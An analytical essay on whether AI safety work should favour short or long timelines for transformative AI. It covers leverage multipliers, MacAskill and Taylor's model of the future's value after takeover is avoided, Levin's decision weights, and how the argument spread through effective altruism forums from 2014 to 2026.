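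Transfer is a good reason to choose a particular project because it means the project also does good in the late scenario, but it doesn't make early scenarios higher-leverage. The distinction matters when comparing projects. Suppose one project does four units of good if AI is early, another does three units if AI is late and none otherwise, and early arrival has a probability of 20%. If nothing transfers, the first project has an expected value of 0.8 and the second 2.4. For the first to be the better choice, it must also do more than two units of good if AI is late, which is over two-thirds as much as the project designed for that scenario.

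Some projects could meet that standard. A method for detecting deception in AI systems would be useful at any date if later systems were similar enough for it to work on them. Personal contacts with officials who will leave office in 2029 would be useful for much less time. The downsides in late scenarios also deserve more attention than Greenblatt gives them. A company that believes powerful AI is coming soon, and that careful people should build it, has a reason to make its own models more capable as fast as it can. If powerful AI would otherwise have arrived late, this could make the danger arrive sooner.

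### The future after takeover is avoided

MacAskill and Taylor's main objection applies even if all four premises are true. The value of preventing a takeover depends on how good the future would be afterward, and that future may be better on some timelines than on others. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point on either a short or a long timeline should focus on the timeline where the future after avoiding takeover would be better.

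They separate two kinds of good. *Takeover impact* comes from lowering the probability that AI systems seize control from humanity, and equals the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. *Trajectory impact* comes from improving that future, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. It equals the improvement multiplied by the probability of avoiding a takeover. In Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter version of the note, they write the two together as:

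ΔEV = (Pₓ − P₀)K₀ + Pₓ(Kₓ − K₀)

Here P is the probability of avoiding a takeover, and K is the value of the future if humanity avoids one. K runs from 0, the value of a future after takeover, to 1, the value of the best achievable future. I have written 0 for their baseline, in which a person does nothing, and x marks the result of using her resources as well as possible. The first term is takeover impact and the second is trajectory impact.

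Suppose that P₀ is 60% and K₀ is 0.20. Raising P to 61% is worth 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.002. Also raising K to 0.21 is worth a further 0.61 × 0.01, or 0.0061. Raising K is worth about three times as much here because the future's value started so low. This comparison doesn't account for how hard each change is to achieve.

MacAskill and Taylor apply this to three dates for the full automation of AI research. In the 2027 scenario, the world is much as it is now. One of today's leading American companies is very likely the first to automate AI research, most industries have adopted little AI, and no binding international agreement covers AI. AI then improves very fast, mainly through better software, which doesn't require new chips or factories. One company or government could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody else could resist it.

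In the 2035 scenario, America probably still leads, but there is a substantial chance that China does instead. Governments and businesses have had most of a decade to get used to AI. By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower.

Longer timelines improve the future's prospects in some ways and worsen them in others. Slower progress gives institutions more warning, and extra years of science and philosophy may help people decide what to do with powerful AI. But later arrival gives China more influence, which MacAskill and Taylor expect to make extreme concentration of power more likely. It also leaves humanity exposed for longer to engineered pandemics and war between great powers, dangers that more advanced AI might reduce.

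### Four factors multiplied together

To estimate K, MacAskill and Taylor assume that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible, and that humanity must clear four hurdles to reach one. First, it must prevent fewer than twenty people from controlling almost all the world's resources. Second, it must avoid other catastrophes. Third, enough power must go to people whose values would become good after careful reflection. Fourth, those people must actually reflect well and reach bargains with others who want different things. MacAskill and Taylor estimate the probability of clearing each hurdle given that humanity has cleared the earlier ones, then multiply the four probabilities. A fifth factor covers everything else, and they set it to 1 for all three dates.

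| Probability of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Empowering good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
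| **Published value of the future** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

Taylor partly explains her figures for concentration of power. In the 2027 scenario, she gives America an 85% chance of a decisive advantage, with a 22% risk of a coup if it gets one. She gives China a 10% chance, with about a 50% risk of extreme concentration in that case. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding extreme concentration. For 2035, she lowers America's chance to 55% and its coup risk to 10%, and raises China's chance to 30%. The total risk falls to about 20% because the lower risk of an American coup outweighs the greater chance of Chinese leadership.

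Two of the results for 2045 contain small errors. Taylor's four factors multiply to 0.157 rather than the published 0.14, and MacAskill's to 0.042 rather than 0.043. Neither error changes the finding that 2035 is the most valuable of the three dates.

The thresholds follow directly. Someone trying to prevent a takeover has more leverage in the 2027 scenario if her reduction in risk there, multiplied by the value of the future there, exceeds the same product for 2035. Rearranging gives:

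(risk reduction in 2027) / (risk reduction in 2035) > K₂₀₃₅ / K₂₀₂₇

The right-hand side is 0.27/0.21, or 1.29, on Taylor's estimates and 0.068/0.044, or 1.54, on MacAskill's. A person who could reduce the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do more good in the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk there by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's estimates or 1.54 points on MacAskill's, which gives the 29% and 54% thresholds.

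MacAskill's estimate of the future's value is only about a quarter of Taylor's, but this hardly affects the thresholds, because they depend only on the ratio between scenarios. Most of the advantage of 2035 comes from the two factors about values and reflection, which are the judgements they trust least. If each author had given those factors the same probabilities for 2027 as for 2035, the thresholds would have been only about 4% and 6%. Taylor calls her numbers for both factors "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection and bargaining.

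The thresholds are also low compared with some differences in tractability and neglectedness. Suppose that the chance of avoiding a takeover is 60% if AI comes in 2027 and 80% if it comes in 2035. Then s(1 − s) is 0.24 for the early scenario and 0.16 for the late one, so the same work reduces risk by 50% more in the early scenario. That is above Taylor's threshold but just below MacAskill's. If the early scenario will also receive less than half as much total work, as seemed plausible above, and log-odds rise with the logarithm of that work, the early scenario's advantage is well above both thresholds. But if the chances of success are 5% and 50%, the late scenario has more leverage even after the same adjustment for neglectedness.

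MacAskill and Taylor describe their note as rough and say that the model's simplifying assumptions are too strong. They initially expected the future to be better on longer timelines, because early scenarios seemed so chaotic, and changed their minds partly after thinking about China's influence. They add that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the 2027 future look most valuable. The claim that 2035 is best depends on their numbers, so it should carry very little weight. They care more about a conceptual point that doesn't depend on those numbers: anyone comparing scenarios has to ask what survival would be worth in each.

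### Different advice for different work

MacAskill and Taylor still advise experienced people who want to prevent a takeover to focus on the nearer scenarios, because they think the greater tractability of those scenarios outweighs the lower value of the 2027 future. They are less convinced that this holds for funders, so they advise funders to focus closer to 2035. They tentatively suggest that people trying to improve the future that follows focus on around 2045.

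The last recommendation rests mainly on the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, which MacAskill and Taylor think is higher on longer timelines. Improving the future does no good if AI takes over first. Suppose again that the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% in an early scenario and 80% in a late one. The same improvement is then worth a third more in the late scenario. But a person who could improve the future only 70% as much in the late scenario would do more good by working on the early one. MacAskill and Taylor don't know whether such improvements get easier or harder with time. People will understand the problems better and have more resources, but they will probably have less influence over the projects that matter. If influence over today's companies is worth as much as its advocates believe, it could reverse this recommendation.

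Greenblatt said he was most sympathetic to the counterargument that a large share of all work should go towards improving the future rather than preventing takeover, and that such work has more leverage on longer timelines. He disagreed with both claims without explaining why, though he said he was very uncertain.

In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill defends the first step. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century and that the future would then have 10% of its possible value. The expected loss from failing to survive is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best possible outcome. The expected loss from surviving without flourishing is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. If the chance of survival were only 20%, the losses would be 8% and 18%, a ratio of 2.25. MacAskill accepts that his argument does not work for people who think catastrophe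 very likely. The argument also compares only the sizes of the two problems, not how much of each an additional researcher could solve.

Delaney counts better futures among the reasons to act on longer timelines, but he finds the reasons to act on shorter timelines slightly stronger overall. He suggests aiming at roughly the 30th percentile of one's own distribution, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. Under Greenblatt's probabilities, that date is about three years away.

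## Turning probabilities into decision weights

Delaney's 30th percentile is a rule of thumb for taking leverage into account. Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy grants at Coefficient Giving, did the calculation with explicit numbers in *Timelines to what?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 11 June 2026. The example of the policy student and her master's degree comes from the same post.

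### Levin's calculation

Levin takes his estimates of when people will make the most important decisions about AI from Greenblatt, who in a conversation endorsed roughly 15% of "decision importance" before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036 and 40% after that. Levin then multiplies each share by an estimate of leverage. He uses 3 for the years before 2029, 1 for 2029 to 2036 and 1/3 for later years, because he thinks early scenarios are more neglected and more tractable. The products are 45, 25, 20 and 13.3. Dividing each by their total, 103.3, gives decision weights of about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

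The 15% is the expected share of important decisions that people will make before 2029, so it can be well below Greenblatt's 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated by September 2028. Suppose people would make 40% of the important decisions before 2029 if automation came by that September, and about 7% otherwise. The expected share is then 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 7%, or about 15%.

Estimates of decision importance are also harder to check than probabilities. By 2029 it should be fairly clear whether AI has taken over AI research, and forecasters can compare their probabilities with the outcome. Nobody will be able to check the 15% this way, since people will still disagree about which decisions were important.

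Levin describes 3 as the multiplier for worlds in which AI comes before 2029, but he applies it to every decision made before 2029, including those in worlds where AI comes later, such as in 2035. On the invented numbers above, about a third of the 15% belongs to those later worlds. Early decisions are neglected in those worlds too, because few people are working on AI safety now, but a much larger field would have years to correct any mistakes. A multiplier of 3 is probably too high for that third.

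### How much depends on the multipliers

Levin's multipliers are rough guesses from a Coefficient Giving staff survey, and he thinks the arguments for larger ratios are about as good as those for smaller ones. It is therefore worth checking how the results change if the correct factor is 1.5 or 6 instead of 3.

| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision importance, unweighted | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
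| Multipliers of 1.5, 1, 1 and 1/1.5 | 24% | 27% | 21% | 28% |
| Levin's multipliers of 3, 1, 1 and 1/3 | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| Multipliers of 6, 1, 1 and 1/6 | 64% | 18% | 14% | 5% |

With Levin's multipliers, the years before 2029 have the most weight and the years after 2036 have the least. With multipliers of 1.5 and 1/1.5, the years after 2036 have the most. The choice between these rows depends on the size of the multipliers, which Levin doesn't claim to know to within a factor of two. Forethought's researchers also doubt that early scenarios have any extra leverage for some kinds of work.

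Changing the multipliers affects some decisions much less than it affects the weights. The policy student should take the job rather than the degree whenever the early multiplier is above 1.2, so her choice is the same in all three weighted rows of the table. She doesn't need to know whether the right weight for the years before 2029 is 24% or 64%. A funder dividing a budget between projects for 2028 and projects for 2040 needs at least a rough estimate of that weight.

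### Counting leverage twice

The following illustration is invented and does not describe anyone's actual reasoning. A reader comes across the figure of 44% without the calculation behind it, and takes it for the share of important decisions that people will make before 2029. She then recalls that early work does three times as much good as work in the following years, and applies the multipliers herself:

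| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin's weights, mistaken for an input | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| After applying his multipliers again | 73% | 14% | 11% | 2% |

Her weight on the years before 2029 has risen from 44% to 73%, though she has learned nothing new about AI. If someone else took her 73% as an input and repeated the calculation, the result would be 90%, the same as applying multipliers of 9 and 1/9 to the original shares.

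Two people could easily count leverage twice between them. A researcher who has already taken leverage into account tells a colleague that she puts 44% on the years before 2029. The colleague assumes that this is a forecast and adjusts for leverage again when deciding what to work on. Both calculations are sensible, but the colleague has started from a decision weight instead of a probability.

Someone could also mistake the 44% for Greenblatt's probability of full automation by the end of 2028, which it overstates by more than half. Levin's post makes both mistakes easy to avoid because it gives the unweighted shares and the multipliers as well as the result. The mistakes are more likely in conversation, where people tend to mention only one number.

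### From weights to plans

Decision weights are most useful for deciding where the next person or the next million dollars should go, because the multiplier of 3 depends partly on how few people are working on early scenarios. If many more people switched to them, the multiplier and the weight would both fall. A decision weight of 44% therefore doesn't mean that 44% of the field should prepare for arrival before 2029. Levin does compare the weights with the field's overall division of effort, and isn't sure that the two are far apart.

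An individual usually can't divide her career in proportion to the weights, so she has to choose between whole plans, each better suited to some periods than to others. Levin points out that a master's degree is a fairly flexible investment, because it still helps a great deal if AI doesn't arrive before 2029. He considers research aimed specifically at late arrival a worse investment, because other people will have more time to do it and the researcher has to guess what AI development will look like in a world that may be very different from today's.

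Delaney suggests planning for the 30th percentile, which reduces all this to a single date. Levin's numbers allow a rough check. If important decisions are spread evenly within each period, Levin's multipliers put half of the total decision weight before early 2030, which is about the 22nd percentile of the unweighted shares. With multipliers of 1.5 and 1/1.5, the halfway point is at about the 40th percentile, and an early multiplier of about 2.2 puts it at the 30th. Delaney was thinking of arrival dates rather than decision importance, so the comparison is loose, but his advice amounts to a slightly weaker preference for early scenarios than Levin's.

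Delaney calls his own rule very simplistic and says that in theory people should consider the effects of their actions on every timeline, weighted by likelihood. Someone who plans for one date may choose a project that is useless if the date turns out to be a year earlier or ten years later. Delaney thinks policy work inside AI companies can matter even on very short timelines, and that work on American government policy matters on nearly all timelines. He thinks work on Chinese domestic policy and the policies of middle powers matters more on medium and long timelines, as does building up the AI safety community.

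A reader of Delaney's post proposed extending this into a table, with projects as rows, arrival dates as columns, and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. Even ratings of high, medium and low would identify projects that look good whenever AI arrives. These projects are especially attractive to people who don't trust their own timelines, who could use the table without settling on a percentile.

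### Hedging against early arrival and betting on it

Ord accepts that people should do somewhat more for early scenarios than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. He calls this hedging. Betting on early arrival goes further, and means planning as though AI will come soon. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should hedge much more than they do, but that professionals who already work on making AI go well are hedging strongly and may even be betting, though he admits it is hard to know everything they are working on.

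He gives no threshold at which a hedge becomes a bet, but Levin's numbers illustrate the difference. A planner who gives the years before 2029 a weight of 44% leaves 56% for later years, and should still be interested in projects that produce results then. A planner who has counted leverage twice has only 27% left for the years after 2028. She may believe she is hedging while making almost the same choices as someone who is certain AI will come early.

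Ord also warns against two misuses of uncertainty. The first is picking whichever credible timeline is most convenient. He compares people who do this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside her town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as before because experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. The second is waiting for the uncertainty to go away. Ord expects it to last until transformative AI is almost here, when only the crudest responses will still be possible.

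Ord's main advice to people in AI safety is to stop dismissing projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field or an organization, doing a PhD, writing a book, or rising through a government department. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities. The organization now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord estimates that it has had thousands of times the effect he would have had by donating alone. About ten years ago he met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field of AI governance. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice.

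After publishing *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's future, Ord decided against writing another because he thought AI was too close. He now thinks he gave that risk too much weight. A book takes him about five years, and he puts the chance of transformative AI arriving in that time at only about 1 in 5, which leaves the book with about 80% of its expected value.

The 80% doesn't include the extra value of working on early scenarios, which Ord says is sometimes the larger consideration. Levin's multiplier gives an idea of how large that value is. Suppose a quick project does three units of good if AI arrives within five years and one unit if it arrives later. With a 20% chance of early arrival, the project's expected value is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 units. A book that does no good if AI arrives early must do 1.75 units if AI arrives later to match it, since 0.8 × 1.75 =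 1.4. Without the multiplier, 1.25 units would be enough.

A threshold of 1.75 rules out many books but leaves room for very good ones. Ord observes that a person's best option is often several times better than her second best. He guesses that if her best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would remain her best about half the time once she accounted for AI timelines. His examples are weak support for this guess because he chose projects that succeeded, which illustrate how much a slow project can achieve but not how many slow projects achieve very little.

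### Why a correct consensus can neglect slow projects

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) that the field could neglect slow projects even if everyone in it had accurate beliefs. He didn't think the consensus was accurate. He gave a 3–10% chance of AGI in the next ten to fifteen years and put his median at around 2075, but his argument doesn't depend on these estimates.

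Suppose all funders agree, correctly, that the most valuable projects are those that help if AGI arrives within ten years. Each funder pays for the few projects it ranks highest without checking what the others have funded. A project that would help in thirty years but not in ten never ranks high enough, so it gets nothing, while the projects for short timelines receive more money than they can use well.

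Suppose ten funders each make one grant, either to fast work or to slow work. The first grant to fast work does ten units of good, the next does nine, and so on down to one for the tenth. The first grant to slow work does six units, the next does five, and so on. A funder who compares only the first grant in each area will choose fast work, and if all ten do so, they achieve 55 units. If seven fund fast work and three fund slow work, they achieve 64. The funders are right that the first grant should go to fast work, but by the eighth grant, fast work is no longer the better choice.

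According to Benson-Tilsen, the neglect then sustains itself. People don't propose slow projects because they don't expect anyone to fund them. Funders see few good proposals for slow projects, but this doesn't trouble them because they think AGI is coming soon. His favourite neglected project is enhancing human intelligence, so that smarter people could eventually solve alignment problems that are too hard for anyone today. In a later comment on his post, he said he still thought the field's portfolio was badly balanced.

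Benson-Tilsen also had a reason to prefer slow work that was unrelated to funders. He believed that if AGI came within five years, nobody would solve alignment in time and everyone would die. He added that this didn't make early arrival any less likely, but did mean that some people should work on other things. Delaney calls this reasoning "playing to one's outs."

His argument about funders is strongest when there are many of them and they don't coordinate. A single large funder can see most of its own grants, and can notice when another grant to fast work would do less good than a first grant to slow work. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving's head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking says it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to AI safety, security and building the field. One team, founded in 2025, works out what to do if transformative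 AI arrives within the next few years. The other AI teams specialize by subject and spread their grants across possible timelines.

That arrangement should protect some slow projects, since most of the teams don't have to justify their grants by appealing to short timelines. But Coefficient Giving also said in a 2026 recruitment notice that it had more promising opportunities than its staff could evaluate. Grantmakers short of time are likely to start at the top of the list and never reach the bottom, which is what worries Benson-Tilsen. The announcement doesn't break down the funding by timeline, so the total doesn't show whether slow projects are being neglected.

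### The reply that the field hedges too little

The commenter on Ord's essay who wanted to lengthen timelines agreed with him that people should hold broad timelines, but denied that the field already hedges well against AI arriving early. He pointed to research on problems other than alignment, much of which assumes long timelines. He had seen almost no reports on how anyone would solve those problems if AI came soon.

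Ord and this commenter may be counting the same work differently. An alignment researcher who expects AI in 2028 is motivated by the prospect of early arrival, but her project won't protect against AI in 2028 if it needs ten years to produce anything useful. It may be that Ord is counting the many people worried about the next few years, while the commenter is counting only the few projects that would be finished in time.

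Nobody in this exchange had measured how the field divides its effort, though Delaney suggests that someone should. Asking researchers which timelines they have in mind would reveal what motivates them. But given the commenter's objection, finding out whether the field is hedged would also require estimating when each project will produce results, and whether those results would still be useful if AI arrived ten years later than expected.

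## How the argument spread from 2020 to 2026

Effective altruists had been making the argument for almost twelve years when Levin published his calculation in June 2026. One of the first people to work it out in detail thought early arrival was unlikely, but several who took up the argument later thought there was a good chance of it.

### Forerunners in 2014 and 2015

In his first contribution, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Toby Ord instead advised effective altruists to spend the next decade mainly on growing their movement, improving their own abilities and working out which risks mattered most. He thought most direct research on particular risks could come in later decades. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for the arrival of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, and so expected most of the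 danger to be 25 to 35 years away. With that much time, he thought it quite plausible that early research on specific risks was worth less than a tenth as much as later research, because it could easily address the wrong problem.

A reader objected the next day, quoting the 25 to 35 years and asking whether that was really a long time. He then briefly stated the neglectedness premise, using arrival in 10 or 50 years as his example, but didn't say which he thought more likely.

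Cotton-Barratt built the same idea into his 2015 models. He wrote that almost everyone agreed AI was much more likely to come later than soon, but the eight colleagues who estimated the ratio for him gave answers ranging from early arrival being about a sixth as likely as late arrival to its being 1.7 times as likely. He recommended more work on early scenarios while treating them as improbable, so he kept his credence in them fully separate from the weight he gave them in decisions.

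Cotton-Barratt expected people to avoid preparing for early AI because they hate looking silly. Someone who gives early arrival a 1% chance and spends twenty years preparing for it will almost certainly seem, in hindsight, to have wasted her time. He also worried that if too many people did this work, outsiders might take it as a sign of confidence that AI was near, and stop listening to warnings about the likelier late scenario when AI didn't arrive. He had therefore noticed, five years before the discussions below, that people could mistake the weight a scenario gets in decisions for a forecast.

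The argument later appeared in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* briefly gives newcomers both reasons for working on near-term risks, cites Cotton-Barratt, and concludes that a community should probably mix work aimed at different dates.

### The question of November 2020

Daniel Kokotajlo brought the argument to LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI alignment. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*, Kokotajlo (2020) said that his timelines had been shortening and that he and many of his colleagues were rethinking their priorities as a result. He asked which considerations, besides probability, should push people towards plans for short or long timelines. For instance, if AI safety is more neglected on short timelines, perhaps he should be "systematically more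 inclined to act as if timelines are short". He posted a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum under the username kokotajlod on 5 November 2020.

Kokotajlo was asking for advice and made no recommendation. In the discussion, he said he already divided his effort between plans for short and long timelines according to his credences, and now thought he should weight short timelines "a bit more than credences alone would suggest". This amounts to multiplying credence by leverage. He added that he would be very grateful to anyone who could show him that plans for long timelines deserved more weight than his credences suggested.

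He also explained what he meant by acting as if something were true, using the example that people are justified in acting as if no black hole is heading for Earth, because if one were, nothing they did would help. He suggested that the same might hold, to a lesser degree, for "warning shots", small AI disasters that alert people before a large one. If humanity has a 10% chance of success with warning shots and 1% without, he probably does more good by preparing for the worlds that have them, even if he doesn't believe they are likely.

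The longest exchange was about Kokotajlo's own influence. He thought Asia was more likely to build the decisive AI if timelines were long, and that he could influence Americans far more easily. A commenter replied that one person's influence is too small to track their country's, just as national income is a poor guide to what any one person earns. Kokotajlo answered that his ideas had to pass through a chain of people to reach someone important, and that the chain was much shorter in America, where his former boss shared a house with a leading OpenAI researcher.

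Others who replied suggested different dates. One expected to have little influence if AI came within four years, so they planned for it to arrive in 4 to 25 years. Another said very long timelines might be as neglected as short ones, because a slump in AI could discredit safety researchers as doomsayers.

### The fire alarm of April 2022

A much more urgent post, *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*, appeared on LessWrong in early April 2022, within days of several striking results that included Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. The author argued from that week's papers that AI had a more than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within 3 to 7 years. An earlier wording, which a commenter preserved, called it "quite likely" that AGI was 2 to 5 years away. The author wanted leading effective altruists to switch the whole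 community to advocacy among AI experts to restrict the use of computing power.

In this post, the author used evidence about AI to arrive at a credence and based a recommendation on it. When a reader called the prediction poorly supported, the author replied that the post was meant to coordinate people who already agreed with it. The author added that the recommended actions were worth taking even for someone who gave 3 to 7 years only a 30% chance. Here the author relied on the size of the danger and the lack of time, and did not claim that early arrival was more likely than not.

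Readers criticized both the post's probability estimate and its plan. One strongly disagreed that AGI had more than a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. Another, who spent time around leading effective altruists, feared that the community would use up its influence raising an alarm without a plan. The author had claimed that nobody would lose credibility by crying wolf, since the effects of AI would be obvious within a few years. A critic replied that the post named no event that could prove it wrong, so the author could claim success whatever happened.

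A commenter on *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* proposed a trade that relied only on the urgency premise. People with long timelines would work on short-timelines projects for three years. If the world survived, people with short timelines would then work on long-timelines projects for fifteen. Neither group would have to change its forecast. The commenter doubted that anyone would accept the trade.

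On 10 April the author retracted the call for an alarm and apologized for a rash post. The author now thought an alarm was unlikely to produce the careful, concerted effort that the situation required, and was unsure whether AI built by current methods would rapidly improve itself. But the author stood by the claims about how soon roughly human-level AI might arrive. The recommendation and the timeline estimate must therefore have been separate in the author's mind, even though the original post did not distinguish them.

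The same month, the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted the 30% and the 3 to 7 years in *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022), bringing the numbers to people outside the forums. Three years later, a commenter returned to the LessWrong post to say that it had been right and its critics wrong, since ChatGPT came out a month after the retraction. The gap was actually more than seven months. Fast progress supports the author's credence, but it doesn't show whether an alarm in 2022 would have done any good.

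### Strategy and career advice in 2022 and 2023

Around the end of 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release, two writers published advice for people in AI governance, covering both AGI arriving before 2030 and AGI arriving later. If it arrived before 2030, they recommended working with the companies already building AI and recruiting senior researchers, who could contribute at once. If it arrived later, they recommended building a larger community, including in China, and working with national governments. Readers could follow the advice however likely they thought each case was.

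Their percentages were harder to interpret. Writing 85% beside a strategy meant the writers were 85% confident that it was more promising on one timeline than on the other. One reader said he was quite confused about what these probabilities meant. Someone skimming a list of percentages under the heading of AGI before 2030 could easily mistake them for forecasts.

Another reader objected to dividing people into those with 5-to-10-year timelines and those with 15-to-20-year timelines. He wrote that moving someone's median by two years changes their probability of AGI by any given date by only a few percentage points. He was extremely worried about risky strategies that look good only to people who are too sure of one date. One of the writers agreed that large funders should plan for the whole distribution and hedge against AGI arriving late, but he thought individuals would lose too much by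 doing the same. He advised them to pick a year by which they wanted to have solved their part of the problem.

The 2023 discussion that included the planner with 500 people grew out of a personal decision. Its writer was considering outreach to undergraduates and high-school students, which takes years to produce results, and he kept asking himself whether to prioritize short or long timelines. He found the reasons to prioritize short timelines moderately stronger, though some people who read his drafts disagreed. He treated probability as a separate question, noting that someone 90% confident of arrival before 2030 should plan very differently from someone 90% confident of arrival after 2070.

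His list of reasons for favoring short timelines still included one claim about probability. He mentioned as an interesting fact that since March 2023 the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, had been getting a year closer every month. The remark has some relevance to the passage it appears in, which is about how much worse it is to expect a deadline too late than too early. But it concerns what forecasters believe, and a reader adding up the list would count it alongside the reasons about leverage.

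Ord's opposite advice also circulated. In April 2023 the Effective Altruism Newsletter recommended his 2014 essay, which the newsletter's editor had noticed coming up in conversations about AI timelines.

### 80,000 Hours turns towards AGI

80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, made the most consequential public decision in this history. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum on 20 March 2025, Bowerman (2025) announced that the organization would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the transition to AGI, while keeping its existing material on other subjects available.

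80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives the organization's wider audience the same three reasons: AI companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030, the risks are significant, and people have done only limited work to reduce them. The first reason is about credence, although "plausible" could mean anything from 10% to well over half. The third is about neglectedness, but it compares AI risk with other problems people might work on, rather than early arrival with late arrival. A person who expected AGI in 2040 could accept the second and third reasons. The announcement therefore draws only partly on the short-timelines leverage argument, and 80,000 Hours needed the 2030 date mainly to explain why it was changing course in 2025.

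A forum reader objected that the announcement cited the Metaculus question on AGI. An AI can satisfy that question by passing some tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and holding a convincing conversation, none of which requires it to do a person's job for weeks at a time. 80,000 Hours agreed that the question was a mediocre stand-in for AGI, and said it had included the forecast mainly to show how far its own and others' timelines had moved. By its own account, 80,000 Hours changed its timelines before it changed its strategy.

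Another reader wanted the decision to continue to depend on that belief, so he asked 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to returning to its broader focus if AI investment fell below a specified level or models failed a specified test by 2030.

### The exchange of 2026

In January 2026 a forum curator brought back Ord's 2014 essay and asked whether, over the previous decade, effective altruists should have invested more in growing their community at the expense of research. One respondent thought they should have, because the big problems demanded more talent than the community had. Another said that people with short timelines dominated the discussion more than the respondent's own credence in short timelines justified. This is one person's impression, but one would expect such a gap between discussion and credence if people discussed each timeline in proportion to its leverage and listeners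 took the discussion as forecasting.

By this time writers were explicitly separating how likely a timeline is from how much impact it offers, as Forethought did in its note on leverage. Delaney complained that people had paid far more attention to likelihood than to impact. His case for neglectedness depended on public opinion. Because the world wasn't taking an early explosion in AI capability seriously, he argued, the few people who did had an outsized influence.

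Ord gave a version of his Forethought essay as a talk at a conference in San Francisco, then published the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum on 18 March 2026. He wrote for people already planning for AI and tried to interest them in slower projects. Greenblatt replied in a comment, keeping his probabilities separate from his reasoning about leverage. Levin's post, which included explicit multipliers, followed in June.

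Ord returned to the subject that summer in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. The episode was recorded on 2 July and released on 6 August, a little under a year and a half after 80,000 Hours announced its turn towards AGI. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) lists among his claims that transformative AI is probably a decade away and that people should hold broad timelines. It also lists as a mistake choosing the plan that minimizes regret instead of the one that maximizes impact. Someone who plans for the earliest date only because she would regret missing it makes this mistake.

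Many of the people in this history knew each other and read each other's work. Ord commented on drafts of Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report, and Cotton-Barratt and Delaney both commented on drafts of Forethought's note. So the argument's repeated appearance is weak evidence that many people arrived at it independently.

### Belief first, argument second

Wherever someone in this sequence describes a change in their own timelines, the change comes before the recommendation. Kokotajlo's timelines were shortening before he asked how to weight them. The 2022 post called for an alarm after its author had read a week of papers and formed a view about dates. 80,000 Hours changed its timelines and then its strategy. Nobody in these documents infers that AI will come early from the claim that early work does more good.

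This order is some evidence that the argument didn't create short timelines in the first place, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. People usually start to wonder how to act on short timelines once their own have begun to shorten, so the posts would tend to show belief first even if the argument later strengthened it. Kokotajlo could also have come across the argument before 2020, since Cotton-Barratt had published it five years earlier. And hardly anyone would write down the inference from leverage to probability, because it is obviously invalid once stated, so if it influences people, it probably does so without their noticing.

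The documents do suggest some indirect ways the leverage argument could affect beliefs about timelines. The 2022 author advised people who couldn't judge the papers themselves not to change their minds much, except in response to how many others agreed. Anyone who deferred in this way would be misled if they counted the wrong people. Suppose a hundred readers support an alarm, but sixty of them think AI has only a 20% chance of arriving early and support the alarm because early arrival would be disastrous. A newcomer who assumes all hundred expect AI soon has overestimated the number by at least sixty. Cotton-Barratt's warning about outsiders describes the same error. The posts make it clear that people could make this mistake, but contain no example of anyone making it.

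### Private conversations and funding

Some of the most relevant discussion took place out of public view. In the 2020 thread, a commenter asked Kokotajlo why he expected computing resources, rather than new ideas, to be the main constraint on building AI. He replied by private message, though his answer would have revealed much about why his timelines were shortening. In 2022 a reader of the fire-alarm post pressed its author to write up the evidence properly. The author gave a brief technical hint, but said the subject was somewhat dangerous to discuss in public and declined to set out a research plan that irresponsible readers might follow.

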